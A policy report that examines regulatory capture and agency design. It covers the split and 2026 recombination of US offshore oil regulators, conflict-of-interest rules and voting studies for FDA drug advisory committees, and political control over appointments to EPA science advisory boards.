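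On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled. Within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. The revenue office opened that October, but the leasing and safety bodies did not separate until October 2011 because their work was so closely connected. Salazar ordered the split months before the independent commission that investigated the spill reported, although NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the split to that commission.

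### Carrigan's test of competing mandates

Carrigan tested whether mixed agencies usually perform worse or whether a few disasters had created that impression. He used the ratings that the White House budget office gave 1,062 federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. He took only each programme's results score, which measured how far it had met its goals. He then averaged these scores within each of 144 agencies, giving larger programmes more weight.

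| Type of agency | Number | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates and has other functions | 38 | 47.9 |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points below the other agencies as a group, and the gap was about the same after he controlled for funding and political leaning. The Cato Institute's review of the book that grew out of this work says that mixed agencies scored 32% lower than pure regulators, but by the dissertation's averages they scored 24% lower. The 32% figure is how much higher the pure regulators scored than the mixed agencies.

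These results support separation, but the mixed agencies' scores do not suggest that promotion or revenue collection crowded out regulation. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, whereas crowding out should have made the regulatory scores lower. Carrigan also examined whether employees of mixed agencies were confused about their agency's goals. In a government survey, 29% of them strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to those goals, against 32% at the other two types of agency. Accounting for this difference reduced the performance gap by only about 14%.

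These findings weaken the claim that a second function always makes officials neglect regulation, but they are less informative about capture. Carrigan counted any agency with both a regulatory and a non-regulatory programme as mixed, even if the non-regulatory programme did not promote the industry the agency regulated. The scores also measured whether programmes met their goals, so a captured regulator with easy goals could have scored well. The raters worked for President George W. Bush's White House and gave higher scores to agencies with a more conservative reputation.

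*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) again finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same targets. An agency with a dual mandate to help oil companies drill and to restrain them faces this conflict.

### Who put production first at the MMS?

Carrigan treats the MMS's two possible conflicts separately, and he doubts that revenue collection weakened safety regulation, because different people did the two jobs in different places. In 2008 more than half of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and almost none in Louisiana, where most of its engineers and investigators were. The revenue staff also performed too poorly to suggest that the MMS had sacrificed safety for revenue collection. Between 1986 and 2009 congressional auditors published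 34 reports that mainly concerned revenue collection and only seven on offshore energy.

Congress tended to respond to the revenue problems with more money. From 1983 to 1997 the number of revenue staff rose by 48%, while the number of offshore staff fell by 22% and the safety programme's budget shrank by 24% after inflation. The safety programme competed with revenue collection for the MMS's funds, and its loss of funding may have weakened oversight without making any inspector more sympathetic to oil companies.

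Leasing and safety were much closer. Their staff worked together in the same offices, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could conflict. But he argues that elected politicians, with public support, decided which goal came first. A separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress, which reduced royalties on deep-water drilling in 1995 to encourage it and in 2006 ordered the MMS to offer more than eight million acres in the Gulf for lease. MMS officials testified at 21 hearings that dealt with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1993, but at none from 1998 to 2009.

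This is a good reason not to blame everything on the MMS's structure, but it does not rule out capture. If oil companies helped to persuade Congress to favour drilling at the public's expense, the capture happened in Congress rather than at the agency. Carrigan shows that politicians pushed for production and that opinion polls moved in the same direction, but he does not measure how much of the politicians' push came from the industry.

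### When a split costs more than it gains

Separate agencies can each concentrate on one goal, but they still have to share information and agree on timing. Suppose a combined agency causes $10 million of harm a year by neglecting safety and $2 million through poor coordination. Splitting it might reduce the harm from neglecting safety to $4 million but raise the harm from poor coordination to $9 million, so the total would increase from $12 million to $13 million.

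Carrigan finds such drawbacks both before and after the MMS was created in 1982. The earlier split between leasing and supervision had produced backlogs and disputes. Within the MMS, keeping offices apart protected regulation from revenue goals but also hindered auditing. When offshore staff received corrected production figures from companies, they did not pass them to the royalty staff, who might not discover an underpayment until years later. The problems were worse onshore, where three agencies had to cooperate.

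He concludes that separation is least attractive when the tasks depend heavily on each other and politicians want both to succeed. A combined agency can also reduce conflict by dividing its staff internally, as the MMS did with revenue. These conditions are sensible, but average costs can mislead when neglect makes a rare disaster more likely. Deepwater Horizon cost BP more than $60 billion, far more than the royalties lost through poor coordination. If a split reduced the risk of another such spill even slightly, that could justify considerable administrative trouble.

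In April 2026 the US government announced that it would recombine offshore leasing and safety regulation in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Interior Department promised better coordination without weaker safety standards. The department also expected to issue drilling permits faster (Newsday, 2026). Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July despite objections from Democrats and environmentalists, who said it reversed a key reform.

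Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, rejected the suggestion that oil companies were behind the merger. He said officials had discussed reunification ever since the split as a way to improve efficiency (Holland & Knight, *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge*, 2026). Carrigan's history makes that explanation plausible, but it does not show that coordination had become bad enough to need a merger. The merger's effects will also be hard to interpret, because the two agencies had already lost scores of employees and the administration wanted further budget cuts (Northey and Stevenson, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, 2026). If safety inspections decline, the cuts could be as much to blame as the return to a dual mandate.

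## Conflict disclosure and waivers on US drug advisory committees

Government agencies need advice from people who know the industry, however the government divides those agencies up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks outside experts whether it should approve a new drug, and some of the best-informed experts have taken money from the drug's manufacturer or its competitors. The FDA publishes transcripts of the experts' meetings, so researchers can test whether advisers with these ties favour those companies.

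### Who sits on a committee

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each covering a subject such as cancer drugs or vaccines. At a public meeting, the company and the FDA's own scientists present their evidence, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the drug and usually votes. The FDA makes the final decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) found that the FDA mostly followed its advisers between 2010 and 2021. It agreed with 97% of votes in favour and 67% of votes against, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* (2025). When they disagreed, the FDA favoured approval more often than its advisers did.

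GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes the two committees that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 regular voting members, including one who represents consumers. The FDA adds temporary members with specialist knowledge, and it invited an average of about 29 people to each meeting. A committee may also have an industry representative, who does not vote and is exempt from the conflict of interest rules because the job is openly to speak for companies. Drug committees usually also include a patient representative with experience of the disease under discussion. Federal law separately requires advisory committees to have balanced membership.

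### Disclosure, recusal and bars

People debating conflicts of interest often confuse three remedies: disclosure, recusal and a bar. Suppose a heart specialist on a committee owns $40,000 of shares in a company whose drug is under review. Under a disclosure rule, she reports the shares and still votes. Under a recusal rule, she keeps the shares but stays out of that meeting, and can still vote on other companies' drugs. Under a bar, she must sell the shares or leave the committee.

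Before each FDA advisory committee meeting, members file a confidential form listing relevant investments, jobs, consulting work and grants, including those of their spouses and dependent children. Federal law generally prohibits members from taking part if the meeting could affect their financial interests. FDA staff must either recuse a member with such a conflict or obtain a waiver, on the grounds that the committee needs the member's expertise or that the interest is too small to matter. If a waiver is granted, the FDA must publish the type and size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

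A member may also have an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with someone at the company, that could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality. The FDA can authorise that member to take part, but it does not publish these authorisations. The public therefore learns about only some of the ties that the FDA has decided to tolerate.

Recusals are more common than waivers. Between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations to meetings of the opioid committees. GAO counted 15 recusals, seven appearance authorisations and one waiver, for a member with between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The other 17 drug committees sent 2,566 invitations up to the end of the 2024 fiscal year, with 123 recusals and 51 waivers, 24 of them for the cancer drugs committee.

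These figures cover only the ties that members reported. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on self-disclosure and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. Yet the federal Open Payments database lists what drug companies pay individual doctors. It has gaps, but staff could use it to find payments worth asking a member about.

### The rules since 2007

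A 2006 review of conflict policies, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, reported that the FDA regularly issued waivers. In 2007 Congress limited the share of committee places that could be filled under a waiver. For 2008 the limit was 95% of the 2007 share, and it fell by five percentage points a year to 75% in 2012. If 16 of every 100 places had gone to members with waivers in 2007, the limit in 2012 would have been 12 of every 100.

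In 2008 the FDA published a ten-step procedure for deciding who could take part in advisory committee meetings. An earlier draft would have barred members with any financial conflict from voting, but the FDA dropped that provision, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*.

Congress abolished the limit on waivers in 2012 and told the FDA to issue new guidance on how it reviews members' interests. The FDA withdrew the 2008 procedure in 2019, intending to update it, and had not replaced it by March 2026. GAO concluded that the public could not tell whether the FDA was making these decisions reasonably and consistently. The health department, which oversees the FDA, agreed to GAO's recommendations, including setting a date for the guidance and explaining current practice in the meantime.

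Waivers did not become common again after 2012, and in fiscal years 2015 to 2024 they never covered more than about 4% of participants. The FDA was apparently willing to keep waivers rare without a legal limit, but it was much slower to explain its decisions. It took outside auditors to document that delay publicly, more than 13 years after Congress asked for the guidance.

### How members with ties vote

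Peter Lurie and co-authors published the first large study of conflicts and voting in 2006. They read the records of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Across all the meetings, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only 1% were recused.

The researchers then recounted votes on particular drugs without the advisers who had conflicts. If a committee had voted 9 to 4 for a drug and three of the nine had conflicts, the recount would be 6 to 4. The recounts were less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but none changed which side had the majority. The researchers found only a weak relationship between some types of conflict and voting.

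This is reassuring about the outcomes, but a recount removes only a member's vote. It doesn't remove any effect the member's comments had on other votes, or show how a replacement would have voted.

In 2014, Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, analysed a larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from those who also had ties to its competitors. She reported odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of members who had no ties. The last column below converts these ratios into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties has an even chance of voting for the sponsor.

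| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Members with ties to several companies may have less reason to favour any one of them. They may also be leading specialists whom every company wants to hire. This distinction could help explain why Lurie and his co-authors found such a weak relationship overall.

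Pham-Kanter's results do not prove that the ties changed anyone's vote. A company may invite specialists onto its advisory board because they already think highly of its drug. Whether the ties influenced the votes matters less to the FDA than to a researcher, because a committee with several such members would lean towards the sponsor either way.

Some payments arrive only after the vote. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs it approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them each received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from competitors. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000 and six received more than $1 million.

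A member who only hopes for such work has nothing to declare. Beim saw the same problem with bank examiners and their future jobs. Still, Piller's figures do not show that companies were rewarding votes. They include money from competitors, and companies have good reason to hire prominent specialists even if those specialists never served on a committee. A stronger test would compare later payments to members who voted for a drug with payments to those who voted against it.

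### The public's representatives

The FDA's rules mainly address direct payments, which are uncommon among patient and consumer representatives. However, many of these representatives help run advocacy groups that accept money from drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one representative was active in a group that had received money from a drug company that year. At 11% of the meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

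Representatives often did not mention these ties at the meeting. They may have reported them privately to the FDA, but such ties are easy to overlook when filling out its form. The relevant section, titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not expressly mention advocacy groups.

Kanter and Mankowitz counted unpaid roles as ties and did not test whether the ties affected votes. When they found no information about a group's donors, they assumed that none were drug companies, so the true figures may be higher. A consumer seat gives the public a vote, but the person who holds it needs the same scrutiny as the scientific members.

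Members of the public who speak at meetings face even weaker rules, since the FDA encourages them to disclose conflicts but does not require it. PharmaVoice describes a study of 1,481 such testimonies over nine years. Speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of them, and those who did were 11% more likely to support the drug. But 82% of testimonies overall supported the drug, and many speakers were patients or carers who badly wanted a treatment.

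### When disclosure makes advice worse

Voting studies cannot isolate the effect of disclosure, because members with ties differ from other members in many ways. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment that did. Students saw jars of coins briefly from a distance, guessed how much money each held, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Other students, who had examined the jars more closely, advised them.

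In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In two other groups, they earned more when the guess was too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers told the guessers about the conflict in only one of those two groups.

| | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
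| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of about $3, but their advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the extra discount was not enough. With disclosure, guessers earned less and advisers earned more than when the conflict stayed secret.

Cain and his co-authors suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. In 2011, the three researchers found a similar effect with estimates of house prices.

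Other experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting, and that it doesn't always backfire. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let the people receiving advice pay to punish their advisers, and found that disclosure combined with this threat reduced bias. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters summarized their result fairly in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*.

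Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower people's trust in advice and still make them more likely to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. This pressure to comply was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could change their minds later. Both conditions hold at the FDA, where staff announce waivers at the start of a meeting and the agency decides afterwards.

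### When disclosure removes the conflict

The advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse their conflict of interest. In three experiments published in 2014 as *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between a payment scheme that rewarded them for misleading the person they advised and one that did not. Advisers were more likely to avoid the conflict if they would have to disclose it. They were also more likely to avoid it when disclosure was voluntary, since they could then say they had no conflict.

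These findings are compatible because disclosure can persuade some advisers to give up their conflicts and make the rest more biased. Its overall effect depends on how many give them up. In the coin experiment, advice exceeded the accuracy group's by $3.68 when the conflict was secret and by $7.68 when it was disclosed. At those rates, just over half of the advisers with conflicts would have to give them up before disclosure improved the average advice. The guesses rose less than the advice did, so about a third would be enough to improve the average guess.

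Those thresholds come from students guessing the value of coins and should not be applied directly to doctors voting under their own names, but the reasoning behind them is useful for choosing a rule. A duty to disclose may lead a specialist to sell shares or turn down a consulting contract before joining a committee, but it cannot undo ten years of company-funded research. Recusal is safer than disclosure if that research tie is serious enough to affect her judgment.

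The FDA's confidential form also differs from the disclosure in the coin experiment, because the staff who read it can exclude the member. A public waiver is closer to the experiment, because it tells everyone about the conflict and still lets the member vote.

### The cost in expertise

Strict rules on conflicts can exclude the people who know most about a drug. In a 2007 study for the FDA, the consulting firm Eastern Research Group found that advisers with waivers tended to have more expertise than those without. The firm doubted that the FDA could easily replace them with equally qualified people who had no conflicts. Goozner later wrote in *Going Back to a New Approach* that the FDA had gone "maybe too far" in excluding experts.

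Publication counts, a common measure of expertise, may exaggerate how much expertise is lost by excluding people with conflicts. Companies pay for many drug trials, so researchers who work with them have more to publish. The number of waivers also suggests that the difficulty of finding experts without conflicts varies by field. About half of the drug committees in GAO's count needed no waivers. PharmaVoice reports that the share of members with conflicts on the FDA's vaccine committee fell from 11% to zero between 2000 and 2024. The cancer committee had 24 waivers and 57 recusals, which suggests that specialists without conflicts are harder to find in that field.

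The FDA can also hear from experts without letting them vote. It invites guest speakers to present scientific information, and those with a conflict may speak if they acknowledge it at the meeting. At the opioid meetings, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their financial interests. Inviting experts with conflicts as guests keeps much of their knowledge available, though a persuasive speaker can still influence the vote. GAO found that the FDA had not published how it decides which conflicts to accept in guests.

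Pham-Kanter's results suggest a rule that would exclude fewer experts. The FDA could exclude everyone who advises only the sponsor and judge people with ties to several companies case by case. Her result for the second group was uncertain, so it would be unwise to assume that their ties are harmless.

### Fewer meetings and new members

In April 2025 Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced a policy against letting employees of companies the agency regulates serve on its advisory committees. The FDA allowed exceptions where a statute requires an industry representative or where no one else has the necessary expertise. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* reports that Makary said hiring between the FDA and drug companies had led people to believe the agency had been "captured by industry".

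The policy probably changed little on the drug and device committees, as Serebrov (2025) pointed out in *Clarification*. Their industry representatives already had no vote, and federal law requires many of the committees to include such a representative. A senior FDA official told RAPS's *This Week at FDA* that the agency had meanwhile laid off the staff who checked members for conflicts. If so, the agency had tightened a rule about declared industry representatives while weakening its ability to find undeclared ties among voting members.

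The number of committee meetings also fell from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to Lawrence (2026) in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The investment bank Jefferies, apparently using a narrower definition, counted seven meetings in 2025 and found that the FDA went against its advisers after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

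George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that meetings on individual drugs were redundant and took too much work. He thought that publishing the FDA's rejection letters made its decisions just as transparent. Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that meetings let the FDA get advice before it makes a decision, while the letters explain the decision afterwards. A health department spokesman also raised concerns about committee members' conflicts of interest and waivers.

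But cancelling meetings did not guarantee less conflicted advice. Makary convened expert panels not subject to the federal law on advisory committees. Lawrence reports that it was unclear how the FDA chose the panellists or screened them for conflicts. Three officials told her that new members of the regular committees now needed White House approval. Career staff had previously handled appointments.

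Meetings on drug applications resumed in April 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026).

A meeting that July showed how much still depended on who appointed the members. The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee, which advises on ingredients that pharmacies may use to make medicines for individual patients outside the normal approval process, considered seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics promote for healing injuries or slowing ageing. Eight of its 14 members had recently been appointed under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who supports wider access to peptides, according to ArentFox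 Schiff's *The (Pep)Tides Turn*. BioCentury reported that seven panel members had ties to peptide businesses. Some FDA officials had raised concerns about such ties internally, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026).

FDA scientists advised against all seven peptides, citing poor evidence and possible impurities. The committee supported six of them. DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026) records that an industry representative attended without a vote, as the rules require. Three of the peptides passed by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention. The totals do not show how the members with reported ties voted, but if three of the eight supporters had ties and the FDA had recused them, the result would have been 5 to 6. Lurie and his co-authors found no meeting in their sample at which excluding conflicted advisers would have changed the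 majority, but these votes were close enough that exclusions could have changed the result.

They also don't show that the peptide industry captured the committee. Kennedy may have wanted members who shared his opinion, without any pressure from companies, and supporters of the peptides argued that patients should have access to them under proper safeguards. The FDA can also reject the committee's advice, and would have to write a formal rule to accept it. But rules that deal with members' ties one meeting at a time offer little protection if an official can fill a committee with people who already agree with him.

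In September 2026 the FDA began a national search for new scientific members and consumer representatives. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Diamantas, who had announced the search, resigned effective 4 December, and that HHS named Sara Brenner to replace him as acting commissioner.

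## Appointment rules for US environmental science advisers

Federal law sets some limits on how officials choose their advisers, and leaders of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have repeatedly tested those limits since 2017. They have barred one class of scientists from advising the agency and have twice dismissed every member of its two most influential advisory boards. Officials can use this power to keep an industry's influence off a committee or to bring it in.

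### "Fairly balanced" membership

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs roughly 1,000 committees that advise US agencies. Agencies must announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and make committee records available. The act also requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. Agencies must make rules to ensure that advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest".

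Congress therefore recognised two dangers, pressure from an industry and from the official who picks the members. But it gave members little protection against that official. Under government-wide regulations, they normally "serve at the pleasure" of whoever appoints them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted this in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). The same official usually sets the length of their terms.

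The balance rule is hard to enforce because the act does not specify which points of view count. A committee on air pollution could have equal numbers of academics and company scientists, yet every member could think the current limits are too strict. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) notes that courts have either declined to judge balance or deferred heavily to the agency.

In March 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts made a rare exception by suspending appointments to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which makes vaccine recommendations. Kennedy, the health secretary, had dismissed all 17 members and chosen new ones. The judge found that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood Vaccination Schedule* (2026). The judge suspended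 13 of 15 appointments after reviewing each appointee's qualifications, according to the government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

That ruling may not last. At an October hearing, one appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Even a successful lawsuit over balance can leave an agency without advice. The government's lawyer complained that the committee could no longer meet, because the lower court might block new appointments too (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

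### The 2017 ban on grant holders

The EPA had 22 advisory committees in 2018. The Science Advisory Board reviews the science behind many kinds of environmental rules. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises on national limits for six common air pollutants. If the EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important respect from the clean air committee's advice, it must explain why. Judges give that advice so much weight that *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, calls agreement with it "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for surviving a court challenge. An industry that could influence the choice of members would therefore have a good chance of influencing the limits.

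In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then EPA administrator, issued a directive that barred anyone receiving an EPA grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. EPA's announcement, *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), quotes him as saying that the agency's science "shouldn't be political science". The ban covered scientists who led or co-led a funded project and anyone else who would gain a substantial direct benefit from a grant. It exempted state, tribal and local governments that received grants. Pruitt also wanted more members from those governments, a wider range of regions and more frequent rotation.

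The EPA had previously let grant holders serve if they stayed out of matters concerning their own grants. Three scientists who later sued over the directive alleged that the agency emailed members asking them to "confirm" that they held grants, and soon afterwards told those who confirmed that it had removed them.

### Fewer academics

GAO compared the committees' membership just before President Trump's first inauguration with their membership about 15 months later. Membership changed most on the Science Advisory Board and the Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises on the EPA's own research.

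| | 19 January 2017 | 31 March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics on the Science Advisory Board | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Science Advisory Board members from the South | 13 of 47 (28%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |
| Academics on the Board of Scientific Counselors | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Industry members on the Board of Scientific Counselors | 1 of 17 | 3 of 15 |
| Government members on the Board of Scientific Counselors | 3 of 17 | 6 of 15 |

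In the equivalent period after President Obama took office in 2009, the share of academics on the Science Advisory Board fell only from 83% to 82%. The grant ban cannot explain all of the change after 2017, because the comparison begins nine months before the directive and Pruitt was also pursuing his other aims. GAO found notable changes in only four of the 18 committees it examined.

The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately reduced the academics' share because 77% was too much for one "stakeholder group", and that adding consultants had improved the balance. The EPA was treating universities as an interest group comparable to an industry. Academics in one field may well share an outlook, but they do not all stand to save money if the EPA relaxes a pollution limit.

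GAO also criticised how EPA had chosen new members. EPA staff normally write a document that lists at least one main candidate and one alternate for each point of view and explains their recommendations. They did not write one for 20 people appointed to the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in the 2018 fiscal year. Senior officials asked for briefings instead and chose from the full list of nominees.

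The EPA said the briefings had allowed fuller discussion. It called GAO's finding "inaccurate and possibly misleading", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*. An administrator is entitled to reject the staff's candidates, but if nobody writes down the reasons, an outsider looking for capture cannot tell whether an appointee was chosen for expertise, politics or industry backing.

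Checks on members' finances were also incomplete. On 17 of 74 disclosure forms, no ethics official had certified that the member complied with the rules. The federal Office of Government Ethics had found similar gaps in forms from 2015, before Pruitt's directive.

### Are grants a conflict of interest?

The directive's defenders had a reasonable argument. Members of the three boards Pruitt emphasised had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving, according to agency figures in The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*. A researcher whose laboratory depends on EPA grants has a reason not to offend the agency. Pruitt and others also believed the committees were biased towards regulation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees* explains. Deference to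 the EPA could distort advice as badly as regulatory capture, although it would not count as capture, which means influence by an industry. Congress also had this kind of deference in mind when it mentioned influence by "the appointing authority".

Opponents replied that the ban would exclude many of the best scientists. Harvard Law School's Emmett Clinic filed briefs against the directive. Its *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) points out that competition for EPA grants is intense, so the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields. The EPA's own handbook had advised that a scientist who won a grant in a peer-reviewed competition could generally give independent advice on other projects. Pruitt's short memorandum explaining the ban did not mention the handbook's guidance and gave no evidence that grant holders had been biased.

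The directive also looks less like a general defence of independence when one compares how it treated different sources of money.

| Possible adviser | Source of money | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| University scientist with an EPA grant | The EPA | Could not serve, even if the grant had nothing to do with the committee's work |
| Employee of a state agency with an EPA grant | The EPA, through the state | Could serve |
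| Employee of a company that a general pollution rule would affect | The company | Could serve, if the rule affected the company only as one of a class |

Under Pruitt, company employees remained subject to the ordinary federal ethics rules. Those rules let both university and company scientists advise on matters of general application, but not on a matter that affected their own employer in a special way. Pruitt tightened the standard only for people with EPA grants. At a congressional hearing in 2019, Representative Mikie Sherrill complained that he had banned some researchers while allowing people paid by industry to serve, Government Executive (2019) reported.

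The exemption for states has a practical justification, because Congress requires a state representative on the clean air committee and the EPA funds many state programmes. But the same reasoning, that some advisers are too useful to exclude, also supports keeping the academics. A consistent rule could have barred both grant holders and employees of regulated companies, or let both serve and recused them from matters close to their interests. Pruitt's rule reduced the EPA's potential influence over its advisers but made more room for industry influence.

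Membership figures cannot prove capture under Carpenter's test, which requires evidence that companies sought the change and helped bring it about.

### Why the ban failed in court

Opponents of the directive filed three lawsuits. Federal trial judges in Washington and Massachusetts concluded that they had no power to review it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, but appeals courts overturned both decisions in 2020. A New York court struck down the ban on 15 April that year.

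The D.C. Circuit issued the most informative opinion six days later. The EPA and the Office of Government Ethics had both concluded that grant holders could serve, and Pruitt had reversed that position without acknowledging the change. He had not considered whether he was excluding the most qualified people. He had also bypassed the ethics office, which must approve an agency's additional ethics rules.

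The judges did not decide whether the committees were balanced or whether grants compromise advisers. They said the EPA could exclude people it had previously accepted if it explained why, so a better-drafted ban might have survived. LexBlog's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* (2020) notes that the New York ruling did not require the EPA to reconsider the membership of any existing committee. Pruitt's appointees could therefore keep their seats.

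### Dismissals in 2021 and 2025

In 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee. Two of the dismissed members returned to the clean air committee later that year, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The National Association of Scholars, a campaigning group of academics, described Regan's move as "of little precedent and dubious legality" in *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*.

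It soon became a precedent. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the EPA's acting administrator dismissed all members of both boards to "reset" them (Reilly, *EPA fires science advisers*, 2025). Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reports that some had two or three years left in their terms. The EPA later said it was reversing the boards' politicisation under Biden, but Reilly found almost no written explanation in the agency's internal emails (*'Do what y'all need to do'*, 2025).

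Both boards then stood empty for more than a year. Lee Zeldin, the new administrator, chose the clean air committee's seven members from a list of 64 nominees. None were academic researchers, who usually make up most of the committee, according to Reilly and Guillén (2026) in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*. EPA's announcement, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026), lists two employees of manufacturers, two state regulators, an eye doctor, a statistician and the chair, Tony Cox, a consultant who held the same post in Trump's first term.

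A month later, under the same balance rule, Zeldin filled the Science Advisory Board mostly with academics, after appointing none to the earlier board. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counts 21 academics among the 37 members, or 57%, and five people from industry. The share of academics is larger than GAO found in 2018.

The clean air committee's advice has changed along with its membership. In 2019 most members of the committee, then chaired by Cox, supported keeping the annual limit for fine soot particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The EPA had disbanded the expert panel meant to help with that review. In 2022 most members of the committee Regan had appointed recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the EPA adopted 9 in 2024. New studies had appeared in between, so the appointments may explain only part of the difference.

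### Limiting the appointing official

Legislators can restrict an official's choice of advisers in several ways. Nobody seems to have measured whether these restrictions change the advice science committees give, so the case for each depends mainly on reasoning and a few episodes.

Fixed, staggered terms slow a takeover. If seven members serve four-year terms and no more than two terms end each year, a new official needs about two years to appoint a majority. Dividing the appointments among several officials, as Texas does with its AI council, can also help, unless they all prefer the same kind of candidate. But a fixed term offers no protection if the official can end it early, as the 2025 dismissals showed.

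Members' terms can also end before anyone is named to replace them. Members of the EPA's Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee (CHPAC) finished their terms in February 2026, and the agency had not named successors by the end of September, according to the letter *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026). Legislators could prevent such a gap by letting members stay until their successors start.

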